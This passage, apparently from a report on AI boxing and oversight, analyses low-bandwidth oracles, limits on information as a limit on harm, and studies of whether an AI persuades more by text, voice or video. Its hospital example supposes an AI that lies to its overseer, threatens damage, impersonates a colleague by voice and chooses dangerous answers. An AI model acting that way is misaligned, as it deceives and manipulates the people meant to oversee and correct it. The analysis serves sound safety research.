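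The proof has a bigger gap for manipulation, since it covers only the agent's goals for the world outside the room. Inside the room, the operator gives the rewards, so the agent gains by being convincing whether or not it is right. It could even threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator rewards it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the threat would be credible, because the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. They regard ordinary deception as a fault that people can correct by trial and error. That is reasonable when the agent has written a flawed research proposal, but less so when a hospital has already deleted its old records on the agent's advice.

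One variant addresses deception by rewarding the agent for the accuracy of the operator's beliefs. The operator reads the agent's text and then states a probability for some future event. The agent's score is the natural logarithm of the probability the operator gave to what actually happened. If the event occurs, the agent scores $-0.11$ when the operator said 90%, and $-2.30$ when the agent had misled the operator into saying 10%. Misleading the operator therefore lowers the agent's score, at least on questions whose answers later become known.

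### Where the guarantee can fail

The low-bandwidth oracle's guarantee depends on the length of the shortest dangerous message, which nobody knows. Armstrong suggests that this message could be very short if the box has a software flaw that the oracle can exploit, or very long if the oracle must convince a large group of sceptics who each hold a veto. Christiano guesses that about 27 bits would be safe, and a choice from a 32-entry list carries only five bits. But he was estimating how many bits it takes to stop a person from cooperating, and causing a bad decision may take far fewer.

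People can avoid estimating the length by examining every entry on the list, but reading the entries isn't enough. Suppose the hospital AI may name one of three weekends for the migration, and only the AI has noticed that the backup system will be down for repairs on one of them. All three dates look equally harmless as text, but naming that one would be dangerous. To identify it, the overseers would have to work out what would happen after each answer, and if they could do that reliably, they would have less need of an oracle.

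*How to safely use an optimizer* proposes a way to exclude dangerous answers without recognising them. The overseers pick a random subset of all possible outputs and require the AI's answer to come from it. Suppose a million outputs would solve the problem, and ten of those are dangerous. A random subset that keeps one output in 10,000 will contain about 100 solutions, with about a 0.1% chance that any of them is dangerous. The method works only if dangerous answers are rare. If one solution in a hundred has a flaw that a hostile AI could use, as seems plausible for complicated plans or software, the subset will contain about one dangerous solution, and the AI can choose it.

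Bits also add up over repeated questions. At one yes-or-no question per working day, the total reaches Christiano's 27 bits in under six weeks and the 100 bits he considers unsafe in about five months. The total matters only if the oracle's rewards aren't episodic, because an oracle with episodic rewards has no reason to spread a message over many answers. Overseers can't easily tell whether the rewards are episodic, but a limit on the total number of questions would protect them either way.

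The count of bits must include everything the oracle controls. If it may decline to answer a yes-or-no question, there are three possible outcomes, and its response can carry up to 1.6 bits. If it can also choose the second within a minute when its answer appears, the timing can carry up to 5.9 more bits. The overseers can remove the timing signal by releasing every answer a fixed time after the question is asked.

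### How much harm one bit can do

A list of permitted answers can prevent flattery, threats and elaborate argument, but not lying, because any list that lets the AI tell the truth about an open question also lets it give the wrong answer. Suppose the overseer asks, "Is it safe to delete the old records?" and the AI falsely answers yes. The AI has manipulated the overseer by misrepresenting the facts, and its one-word answer could lead to the destruction of the hospital's records.

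One bit can have such a large effect because people have already prepared the action it triggers. The staff have written the deletion command, someone has permission to run it, and the overseer has decided to act on the reply. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* makes a related point about a toy world consisting of a single tape of bits, where one bit of knowledge can unlock any amount of control, but only if the world is already set up to allow it.

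Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues more generally, in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, that limiting bits need not limit harm. The paper uses Lampson's confinement problem, in which a program might leak a customer's data to the program's owner. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging fact first. But if the program and its owner can both reason, and both know which fact would hurt the customer most, they can settle what the signal is about without using the channel. The program could then use a single bit to tell the owner whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

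On this view, a cap on bits limits harm only under one of three conditions: the sender doesn't act strategically, the two parties lack a shared sense of which fact matters, or the cap is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact. The last of these can be extremely demanding. If one patient in a hundred has a certain diagnosis, the information in whether a given patient has it is, on average,

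$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

Even a one-bit channel is more than ten times too wide to rule out manipulation. Capping the output does work when the harm requires leaking a lot of data, since a program that can leak only one bit can't leak ten thousand medical records.

Schroeder de Witt writes about two parties who cooperate against a third, whereas the hospital's overseer is not conspiring with the AI. The argument probably still applies, because conspirators need a shared understanding of what their signal refers to, and the overseer openly supplies one when she asks her question. It also follows from the argument that she can protect herself by limiting what an answer can set in motion. If a "yes" only moves the old records to an archive for six months, a false "yes" does far less harm, even though the AI has sent the same bit.

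### Are the answers too thin to matter?

Some critics of boxing think such designs can be made safe but not useful. Their example is an oracle that reports only whether a given theorem has a proof. They concede that it might advance mathematics by decades, but say it would do little for a problem like AI safety, where most of the difficulty is knowing which theorem to ask about. If the oracle could also suggest theorems, it would again have a high-bandwidth channel to its overseers.

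*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes how this oracle would work. The AI writes a formal proof, and a simple program checks it, reports one bit saying whether it is correct, and discards the proof. No person reads what the AI wrote. The same method works for any problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions where a program can quickly confirm a "yes" given the right evidence. The bit is also more trustworthy than an answer the AI simply selects, because the AI can't produce a "yes" without valid evidence. But it can withhold that evidence, so the absence of a "yes" doesn't show that the true answer is "no".

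The hospital could use this to ask whether any schedule would move all its systems in one weekend without shutting down two that depend on each other at the same time. The AI would propose a schedule, and the checker would confirm that it works and then delete it. The hospital would know for certain that such a schedule exists, but it wouldn't have one to use. If it keeps the schedule, the AI can again send it more information. For example, if 1,024 different schedules would pass the check, the AI's choice among them carries up to ten bits, and one of them may suit the AI better than the hospital.

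## Are voice and video more persuasive than text when the message comes from people?

A text-only rule removes an AI's face and voice but leaves its choice of words open, unlike a rule that limits it to a short list of permitted answers. How much the text-only rule protects an overseer therefore depends on how much more persuasive a face and voice would make the AI. Psychologists have compared spoken and written persuasion since the 1930s, and their results with human speakers are a reasonable basis for guessing how much more persuasive an AI would be on a video call than in text.

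### Believing a video and agreeing with it

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that tested 72 video clips on 7,609 Americans. The first used 48 political advertisements on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned respondents to watch the clip, read a transcript or receive nothing. The transcript reproduced every spoken word and described the important images, so readers got nearly the same information as viewers.

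Respondents then answered questions on five-point scales. After a clip in which Senator Bernie Sanders called for free public college, they rated whether he had really said this and whether they agreed with him. The first rating measures belief that an event happened, and the second measures persuasion.

Compared with the transcript, video raised belief by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 moves someone from the middle of the group to above about 60% of it. Video raised agreement by only 0.08 and 0.11, which would move the same person above 53% or 54%. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, those gains in agreement would be two or three points.

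The largest gain in agreement for any of the 72 clips was smaller than the smallest gain in belief. The gap between the two gains varied little with respondents' age, party or political knowledge.

Wittenberg and colleagues had expected video's effect on whether people believe a politician said something to differ from its effect on whether they agree with him. Although video may be easier to take in than text, and people tend to accept what they process easily, footage of Sanders proposing free college is excellent evidence that he proposed it but almost no evidence that the proposal is good. Viewers can be certain he said it and still disagree, and readers who doubt the quotation may support free college anyway.

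The larger effect, on belief, may matter more to the hospital overseer, because her decision depends on facts. She will probably find it easier to believe that a trial migration succeeded if the AI plays her a recording of it than if the AI describes it. Wittenberg and colleagues used only genuine footage, so they showed that video helps people believe things that did happen. Video would presumably also make a convincing fabrication easier to believe.

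The effect of video on agreement was "minimal" in absolute terms, but video roughly doubled the effect of text. Reading a transcript raised agreement by only 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations over receiving no message. This could mean two different things for a strong persuader. Suppose an AI's text can shift the overseer by 0.5 standard deviations. If a face and voice add a fixed amount, a video call would shift her by about 0.6, and a text-only rule would hardly help. If they double the effect of the words, the call would shift her by 1.0, and the rule would halve the AI's influence. These experiments can't show which is right, because none of the messages was strongly persuasive.

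The design probably overstates video's advantage, since a transcript is dull to read and a good opinion article would have persuaded more readers. It could also understate the advantage, because respondents had to give both formats their attention, while people scrolling through social media may stop for a video and skip the text. The second problem matters less for an overseer whose job is to read what the AI sends. The researchers measured attitudes immediately, so video's small lead may also fade with time.

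Some evidence on behaviour points the same way. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* describes a trial of an obesity-prevention programme for Dutch adults. People who received either version ate less than a control group, but only those who received the video version had a lower body mass index. Neither version changed how much people exercised.

### Difficult messages and likeable speakers

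A small average advantage for video can hide large differences between messages. In *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, Chaiken (1975) presented 252 students with an argument of about 955 words, supposedly by a law student. It claimed that a company that had failed to pay its workers a Christmas bonus owed them nothing. Some students received an easy version with sentences of about 20 words, and others received the same arguments in rarer vocabulary and sentences of about 30 words. Each student watched the speaker on video, heard only the sound, or had seven minutes to read the text.

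The students then gave their opinion on a 15-point scale. The table shows how many points closer they were to the company's side than students who had heard no argument.

| Format | Easy version | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 4.78 | 3.02 |
| Sound only | 3.75 | 2.32 |
| Text | 2.94 | 4.73 |

Video was the most persuasive format for the easy version, and text was for the difficult one. Averaged over both versions, video scored 3.9 points and text 3.8. Comprehension partly explains why the best format depended on difficulty. Readers recalled an average of 2.4 of the three arguments, while the other students recalled about 1.9 or 2.0. Viewers couldn't rewind to a hard sentence the way readers could reread it. Students also found the difficult version unpleasant to watch or hear, and those who disliked the experience changed their opinions less.

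A plan to move a hospital's records is difficult material, so putting it in writing could make the AI *more* persuasive. If the overseer agrees because she has understood the reasons, her judgement has improved, and the safeguard hasn't necessarily failed. But Chaiken's students had read a summary of both sides' positions before they received the argument, whereas an overseer may know only what the AI tells her. Understanding a one-sided argument better won't protect her if the argument leaves out the decisive fact.

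Whether video is more persuasive than text can depend on the speaker. Chaiken and Alice Eagly reported in 1983 that a likeable speaker persuaded people more by video than in writing, while an unlikeable one did better in writing. Stiff and Mongeau (2016), in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, attribute this to video drawing attention to the speaker, which helps only if the audience likes the speaker. They describe similar results for trustworthy and untrustworthy speakers, and conclude that no medium has an overall advantage. *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics* found that the source's likeability made more difference in a recorded phone advertisement than in a written one, while expertise made more difference in writing.

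The mixed results for human speakers offer limited reassurance about AI. Most people can't change their face and manner much, but a developer can give an AI any face and voice, and is unlikely to choose unpleasant ones. The relevant result for an AI speaker is therefore that video makes likeable people more persuasive. However, Chaiken (1980) found that likeability had little effect on people with a personal stake in the issue, who responded to the number of arguments instead. An overseer who will be held responsible for lost records has such a stake.

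### Saying yes without being convinced

People sometimes agree to things, such as approving a plan, without changing their minds. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had 45 students each ask ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire, either face to face on campus or by email. On average, 7.15 of the ten strangers agreed in person, compared with 0.21 by email. The students had expected about five to agree in either case.

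Much of that 34-fold difference probably reflects emails that nobody read or that looked like spam. The university's ethics board stopped the email requests because it worried that students were spamming each other. A second experiment is closer to the situation of an overseer, who has to read the AI's messages. It counted only people who had already accepted a dollar to complete a short questionnaire, and asked them to correct a document for free. On average, 5.43 out of seven people agreed in person, compared with 2.43 by email. The email figure is unreliable because it comes from only 44 people, whose answers the researchers sampled repeatedly to stand in for 210.

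An AI can't make requests in person, so the comparison between calls and email is more useful. *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021) describes a follow-up in which Roghanizad and Bohns had 490 people ask 1,490 others to proofread half a page. Requests in person worked best, and phone and video calls both worked better than email. The National Association of Realtors, in a summary for its members, reports that calls were 86% more effective than email. Video calls had no clear advantage over phone calls. If that holds for an AI, a rule that bans video but allows phone calls would give up most of the protection of a text-only rule.

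A call nearly doubled compliance, while video barely changed people's attitudes. One difference is that the person on the call is waiting for an answer. Bohns says that people agree to things they would rather not do "because they feel bad saying 'no' in the moment". Reynolds (2022), in *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email*, notes that the follow-up didn't establish the cause, and that a feeling of connection could explain the result just as well. In the earlier experiments, people asked in person trusted the requester more and felt more uncomfortable about refusing.

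If awkwardness is the cause, a text-only rule ought to block this kind of influence, because the person says "yes" without being given any reason to. Experiments that measure only attitudes would also not detect it. But proofreading half a page is a small favour that people lose little by granting, whereas the hospital overseer's job includes refusing, and a wrong "yes" could destroy patient records. She may also feel no embarrassment about turning down a piece of software.

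### Does text hide the signs of a lie?

Seeing and hearing a speaker might also protect the overseer by helping her notice when the speaker is lying. If so, a text-only rule would remove that protection along with the persuasive force of voice and video.

Most people are poor at spotting lies in any format. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to assume that others are honest.

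In lie detection, the medium mattered mainly when it removed the words. Bond and DePaulo found that people did worst with silent video, by 0.28 to 0.44 standard deviations, and found no significant difference between transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound. A later study, described on a London School of Economics blog, found the same pattern among American, Indian and Spanish judges.

In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) expected video to make people worse at catching lies by distracting them from the words. Their 246 participants each judged whether eight accounts of bad experiences, such as an accident or a crime, were true or invented. The accounts were presented as video, sound or transcript, and the format again made no significant difference. With about 650 judgements per format, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage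 points, but it would probably have detected a large one.

These results make sense if faces reveal little about whether someone is lying. Bogaard and colleagues cite a review that found almost three-quarters of 158 supposed signs of lying had no connection with it. What people say is more informative, because liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more often. An overseer can find those signs in a transcript, which she can reread.

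A synthetic voice may lack even the few signs of lying found in a human one. According to one theory that Bond and DePaulo discuss, liars give themselves away because they feel guilt or fear of discovery and can't completely hide it. A text-to-speech program only turns words into sound, so if the hospital AI sends it "The backups passed every test", it produces the same calm voice whether or not they did. A newer system that generates words and sound together could conceivably let some trace of a falsehood into its tone, but there is no reason to expect that trace to resemble human nervousness. An overseer who listens for nervousness and hears none could therefore become more confident in a false statement than if she had read it.

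### Telling real recordings from fabricated ones

Video and sound do help people with a different problem, deciding whether a recording is genuine. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) presented real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In the fabricated videos, software had matched the president's lips to words he never said. The false speech came from voice actors in one experiment and from text-to-speech software in two others. In one of those two, the researchers didn't mention fakes and only asked what came to mind.

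| Format | Correct answers, fakes voiced by actors | Correct answers, fakes voiced by software | Software-voiced fakes that raised suspicion unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% | 13% |
| Video with sound | about 85% | 74% | 32% |

With only a transcript, participants did little better than guessing at which speeches were fake. Sound and video helped a great deal when actors supplied the voices, and less when software did. The voices may not explain all of that difference, because participants in the first experiment knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one. In a separate experiment that made a fairer comparison, participants still recognised more of the fake videos with an actor's voice (83%) than of those with a synthetic voice (72%). Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, found a similar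 rate for sound alone, with 529 listeners spotting 73% of synthetic voices. Giving listeners examples beforehand helped only slightly.

Video can also make a false voice more believable. In another of Groh and colleagues' experiments, participants tried to tell when an actor's voice had replaced the president's in a real speech. They caught the actor about 85% of the time from sound alone, but only about 75% of the time when they also saw the real footage of the president.

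The hospital overseer knows she is dealing with an AI, so she doesn't have to work out whether its voice is human. But when the AI passes on evidence from somebody else, she faces the problem Groh and colleagues studied. Suppose it falsely reports that the head of IT has approved the migration. She might notice that the voice or lips are wrong in a fabricated recording, but if the AI can only send text, she can only judge whether the approval sounds like something he would say.

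She shouldn't count on noticing, though, because participants who weren't warned questioned only a third of the fabricated videos. Both research teams also used synthesis tools from 2023 or earlier, and better tools leave fewer flaws. If people still trust video more than text as the flaws disappear, fabricated video will become more dangerous than fabricated text, and the case for a text-only rule will strengthen.

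If an AI's face and voice affect people as a human speaker's do, moving the hospital AI from a video call to a chat window should slightly reduce its influence on the overseer's opinions, by about 0.1 standard deviations. The reduction could be larger if a live call makes it awkward to refuse, but a plan that is hard to understand might even persuade her more in writing. She would be almost as good at catching the AI in a lie, but she couldn't examine any recordings it relies on. The hospital can avoid this problem by limiting only the AI's messages to text and letting her get the original recording from the hospital's own files or phone the head of IT herself.

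## Does an AI influence people more through voice or video than through text?

To test the text-only rule directly, researchers would give one AI the same goal and facts in every format, randomly assign people to deal with it by text, voice or video, and count how many believed a false claim or approved a bad plan. The safeguard depends on this comparison more than on any other, but no adequate experiment appears to exist, partly because the existing ones are too small. If a face and voice add about 0.1 standard deviations to an AI's influence, as they do to a human speaker's, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people per format for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiments that compare formats directly have had between 23 and 100. Much larger experiments have tested AI voices, but they either had no text group or used a different test for text.

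### The same AI in text, voice and video

In *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 American adults to four groups of 23. Three groups talked for several minutes to an AI that played the participant's future self. One group communicated with it by text, one heard it speak in a clone of the participant's voice, and one heard the cloned voice while seeing an animated, artificially aged version of the participant's face. The fourth group, for comparison, talked to a chatbot with a neutral voice.

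Afterwards, people in the first three groups felt more connected to the person they would become in 30 years. Compared with the fourth group, the gain was 0.76 points for voice, 0.74 for the animated face and 0.60 for text. The formats did not differ significantly in these gains or in how persuasive participants found the AI. But the groups were so small that a difference had to be about 0.8 standard deviations, eight times the advantage of video with human speakers, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An enormous advantage for voice or video is therefore unlikely, but a modest one could easily have been missed.

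The format also changed what people talked about. Just over half of the text conversation was about careers and business, while people who heard a voice or saw a face spent more of their conversations reflecting on life and the future. So even when the same model runs every version, a comparison of formats partly compares conversations about different topics.

An avatar had a clearer advantage in *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), an experiment with 576 Americans. Participants saw four pairs of equally priced products and chose one from each pair, where one product had less packaging than the other. They made these choices twice. In between, one group typed to a text chatbot about sustainability for at least five minutes, and another spoke about it for at least as long with an avatar, a picture of an ordinary, unnamed woman with a synthetic voice. Both AIs had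 the same facts and similar instructions. A control group had no conversation.

The table shows how far each AI moved people compared with the control group. Only the avatar's 0.40 is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Text chatbot | Avatar of an unnamed woman |
|---|---|---|
| Low-packaging choices out of 4, straight afterwards | 0.00 | +0.40 |
| Environmental attitudes from 1 to 7, straight afterwards | −0.05 | +0.06 |
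| Low-packaging choices out of 4, two months later | −0.05 | +0.26 |
| Environmental attitudes from 1 to 7, two months later | +0.03 | +0.09 |

The avatar led people to make an average of 0.40 more low-packaging choices each than the chatbot did (plausible range 0.10 to 0.67). It had no significant advantage on attitudes, and neither AI made people more willing to donate to a climate cause or share information about climate change.

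Persuasion between people follows a similar pattern. Calls make people much more likely to comply with a request, while video barely changes their opinions. This matters to an overseer because approving a plan is more like choosing a product than filling in an attitude scale. She may have to decide right after the conversation, while the AI's voice is fresh in her mind. She also might not notice the influence, since participants rated the avatar and the chatbot equally credible, at 4.69 out of 7, even though only the avatar changed what they chose.

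There are several reasons to be cautious about the 0.40. The choices were hypothetical, and after five minutes discussing packaging, participants could easily guess which product the researchers hoped they would choose. Speaking with the AI may have made them more eager to oblige. The avatar group also spoke instead of typing, so the picture, the AI's voice or the act of speaking could each have caused the difference. Different software produced the avatar's and the chatbot's replies, and their content differed somewhat. The chatbot had no effect, which is odd because AI text reliably changes people's views in other experiments. The researchers had asked both AIs for a neutral, everyday conversation, so the result may not apply to an AI that is trying as hard as it can to persuade.

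Three other groups spoke with avatars of a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson. The whale raised environmental attitudes by 0.41 points more than the text chatbot and 0.31 more than the unnamed woman. The whale and the woman both had a voice and a picture, but the whale had a different character and script. The researchers had told it to describe Arctic change as an animal living through it. A text chatbot could follow most of that script even under a rule against voice and video.

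Only one of these experiments involved sustained argument. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued against each participant's view on statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". It sent four messages, and participants rated their agreement after each one. It shifted views more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did, both among 32 people who used text and among 24 who used audio.

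Those groups are far too small to rank the formats. The audio group could also read a transcript during the conversation, so the experiment compared text with text plus sound and didn't test voice alone. An overseer on a call might well have a transcript too, which would let her reread a difficult claim.

Nobody in Moore and colleagues' experiment saw a face, and Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn used still pictures. The evidence on a moving AI face therefore comes only from the 23 people in *Future You*. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) presents software for adding an avatar to a commercial voice assistant but leaves the effect of the added face for researchers to test.

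### OpenAI's separate tests of text and voice

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for a model that people could talk to aloud, rated the persuasion risk of voice as low, while text marginally crossed into medium. The two tests differed in much more than format, so these ratings don't show that GPT-4o was more persuasive in writing.

For text, participants read articles by GPT-4o or chatted with it about political topics, and the researchers compared the effect with that of articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons. For voice, more than 3,800 people listened to a recording of an AI or a human, or had a spoken conversation with one, then said which party they would hypothetically prefer. The AI's recordings had 78% of the effect of the human recordings, and its conversations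 had 65% of the effect of the human conversations.

Those percentages depend on how persuasive the human speakers were. Suppose a professional's article shifts opinion by 4 points and a human recording shifts it by 6. An AI that is as persuasive as the article in text and 78% as persuasive as the recording in voice would shift opinion by 4 points in text and 4.7 points in voice. It would be more persuasive in voice but get a lower rating there. OpenAI doesn't report the text and voice results on a common scale, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

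In the voice test, OpenAI measured the effect again a week later and found 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for recordings, so almost nothing seems to have remained. But even a short-lived effect could lead an overseer to approve an irreversible plan on the day of the call. The tests are also more than two years old. AI has since out-persuaded expert humans in text, so the figure of 65% of a human's effect is probably a poor guide to what a current voice model could do.

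### Does it matter whose voice it is?

If a voice adds to an AI's influence, some voices should add more than others. Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young and Purdue universities tested whether it matters if the AI sounds male or female. They recruited about 4,300 American adults and asked for their views on government spending on defence and on aid to the poor, Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. An AI then phoned each person to argue about one of those topics.

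According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news summary of the study, the calls lasted two or three minutes, with GPT-4o writing the replies and 14 synthetic voices delivering them. The researchers told participants in advance that they would be talking to an AI, and the calls still moved attitudes towards the AI's side on average. Век doesn't give the size of the shift, and the study can't show how much the voice contributed because nobody had the same conversation in text. The experiment had 4,300 participants, enough to settle the question if it had included a text group.

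Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. If half the participants heard each voice, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary from the researchers' own laboratory, adds that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clash with gender stereotypes. The summary describes this result as exploratory and in need of further testing. The topic and the listener mattered more than the voice. People changed their views more on defence than on aid, and women changed theirs more than men did.

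The null result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that one of the most noticeable features of a voice has little effect when the instructions behind the words stay the same. But it doesn't cover a voice tuned to a particular listener. The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes research by Kimberly Hyun, who found that people are more easily persuaded by voices like their own. Hyun measured timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices even at the same pitch and volume.

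Hyun compared the voices of entrepreneurs on *Shark Tank*, a television programme where they ask investors for money, with the voices of the investors who backed them. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, campaigns raised more when the speaker's voice was close to the average for the intended audience. This evidence doesn't prove that the voice was responsible, because people who sound alike may also share an accent or a background. But Hyun also ran four experiments with advertisements, and participants trusted similar voices more.

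Hyun's speakers happened to sound like their listeners. A developer could give an AI that resemblance deliberately, since cloning software needs only a few seconds of someone's speech. It is unclear whether a clone works as well as a natural likeness. In *Future You*, people who heard a clone of their own voice responded much like people who read text, though with 23 people per group, the study could have missed a large effect. The Kickstarter result suggests that an AI could gain some influence by using an average voice, even without a recording of the overseer.

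During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI responded by allowing only preset voices, which it had made with actors, and by running a second program that stops the output if the voice changes. In OpenAI's internal tests, that program caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. If the hospital wants a spoken assistant, it could use a similar arrangement, which would let the overseer talk to the AI but prevent it from matching its voice to hers or copying a colleague's.

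Imitating a colleague is the more serious danger, because the overseer already trusts that colleague. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the persuaders they studied were all strangers to their audience, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. They doubt that AI's advantage over human strangers would extend to persuaders the audience already trusts. But an AI that phones the hospital overseer in the voice of the head of IT wouldn't have to be more persuasive than that person if the overseer believes the call is real.

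### Attachment is a different harm

An overseer may also become attached to an AI, and might then be reluctant to correct it or shut it down even if it has never changed her mind. OpenAI expected voice to make attachment more likely. Its report on GPT-4o warns that a humanlike voice may lead people to trust a model more than they should, and describes early users who seemed to be forming a bond with the model, including one who told it, "This is our last day together."

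In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) tested the idea with 981 people over four weeks. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The engaging voice was more expressive in both what it said and how it said it. Participants rated their loneliness from 1 to 4 and their emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. Dependence meant feeling that they needed the chatbot and being upset by separation from it.

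| Format | Average minutes of use per day | Loneliness compared with text | Dependence compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | – | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 |

After four weeks, people who used the chatbot by voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people who used text. This advantage faded with heavier use. Among people who used the chatbot for longer each day, those with the neutral voice socialised less with other people than text users did and showed more signs of compulsive use.

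However, Fang and colleagues found the differences in loneliness and dependence by comparing people who had used the chatbot for the same length of time. This undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because the voices themselves made people talk for longer. Six minutes a day was average with the engaging voice but unusually long with text. Text users who stayed that long may have been lonelier or more inclined to attachment from the start, which would make voice look better than it is. People also spent about 40% more time with the engaging voice than with text, which is firmer evidence and supports the worry about voice.

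The apparent benefit for loneliness may not be real. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* reports that a four-week randomised trial of text and two voice modes, almost certainly this one, found no significant effect of format on loneliness or socialising. The differences were tiny in any case. Voice and text differed by at most 0.11 points on a five-point scale of dependence, and most participants started near the bottom of that scale.

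Fang and colleagues found that text drew more emotional content and self-disclosure from users than voice did. Similarly, MSI's *How to Communicate With AI Agents*, a summary of marketing research, reports that people prefer to share information with a human by voice but with an AI by text. An overseer who confides in a chat window gives the AI material it could use to influence her, such as which colleague she distrusts or how worried she is about missing a deadline. A text-only rule might therefore increase this risk. The hospital could reduce it by limiting her conversations with the AI to the migration and not letting the AI store personal details between them.

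### What a text-only rule would take away

The strongest argument for the rule is that it prevents impersonation by voice. If the hospital AI can't produce sound, it can't phone the overseer pretending to be the head of IT. But it could still send her an email in that person's name, and readers are poor at recognising fabricated words from a transcript alone. The rule helps only to the extent that she would trust a familiar voice more than a familiar email address. To prevent written impersonation, the hospital has to control which accounts the AI can use.

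The rule would plausibly also remove some influence that comes from a warm voice, but there is little sign that warmth changes opinions much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a well-powered study of video conversations in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make people more persuasive. Warmth may have more effect on how long someone stays in the conversation, as with the engaging version of ChatGPT, and more time with an overseer gives an AI more chances to persuade them.

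An avatar can also influence people in ways that text can't. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn mention earlier research in which a virtual character became more persuasive by copying people's gestures without their noticing. For an AI to do this, it and the overseer would have to see each other. The AI could also learn things from her voice that it wouldn't learn from typed words, such as when she hesitates. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to guess at personal traits like intelligence from a user's voice, which suggests that it took this possibility seriously. If the AI must answer in text but the overseer talks to it through a microphone, it can still hear that she is unsure and press the point in writing. To prevent this, a text-only rule would have to cover the overseer's messages as well as the AI's.

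Text is also easier to monitor. If the hospital AI can only write, a second reader or an automatic filter can check exactly what the overseer read. OpenAI, by contrast, checked GPT-4o's speech for harmful content by running a filter over a transcript, which wouldn't show whether "You should approve this today" was said calmly or menacingly. OpenAI evidently thought delivery mattered, because it restricted violent and erotic speech on the grounds that it may be more evocative aloud than in writing.

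The rule would still leave the AI free to write whatever it likes, and GPT-5 changed people's minds with only four written messages.

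## Does limiting the length and speed of an AI's text make it less persuasive?

In one of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of an AI's messages. That experiment is the most direct test so far of whether lower bandwidth weakens an AI's influence.

The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age, before and after chatting with a persuader. Each chat lasted two to ten exchanges, typically about 14 minutes. The persuader was either a person or an AI, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. Every AI had instructions to argue with facts and evidence.

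### AI against expert humans

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to specialists. One specialist group was the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. A third specialist group was professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best persuader in each group except the survey workers won £1,000.

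The table gives the shift in agreement that each group produced.

| Human persuaders | People | Shift in agreement (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Across the first two experiments, the AI's average shift was 13.9 percentage points. None of the 275 people who competed against it in those experiments matched that, and the best of them, a coached debater, reached an estimated 9.9. During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and cited more facts, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from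 chance.

### Holding the AI to a human pace

Before coaching, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and started to arrive in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a restricted AI, with a target of 51 words per message and an average delay of 92 seconds.

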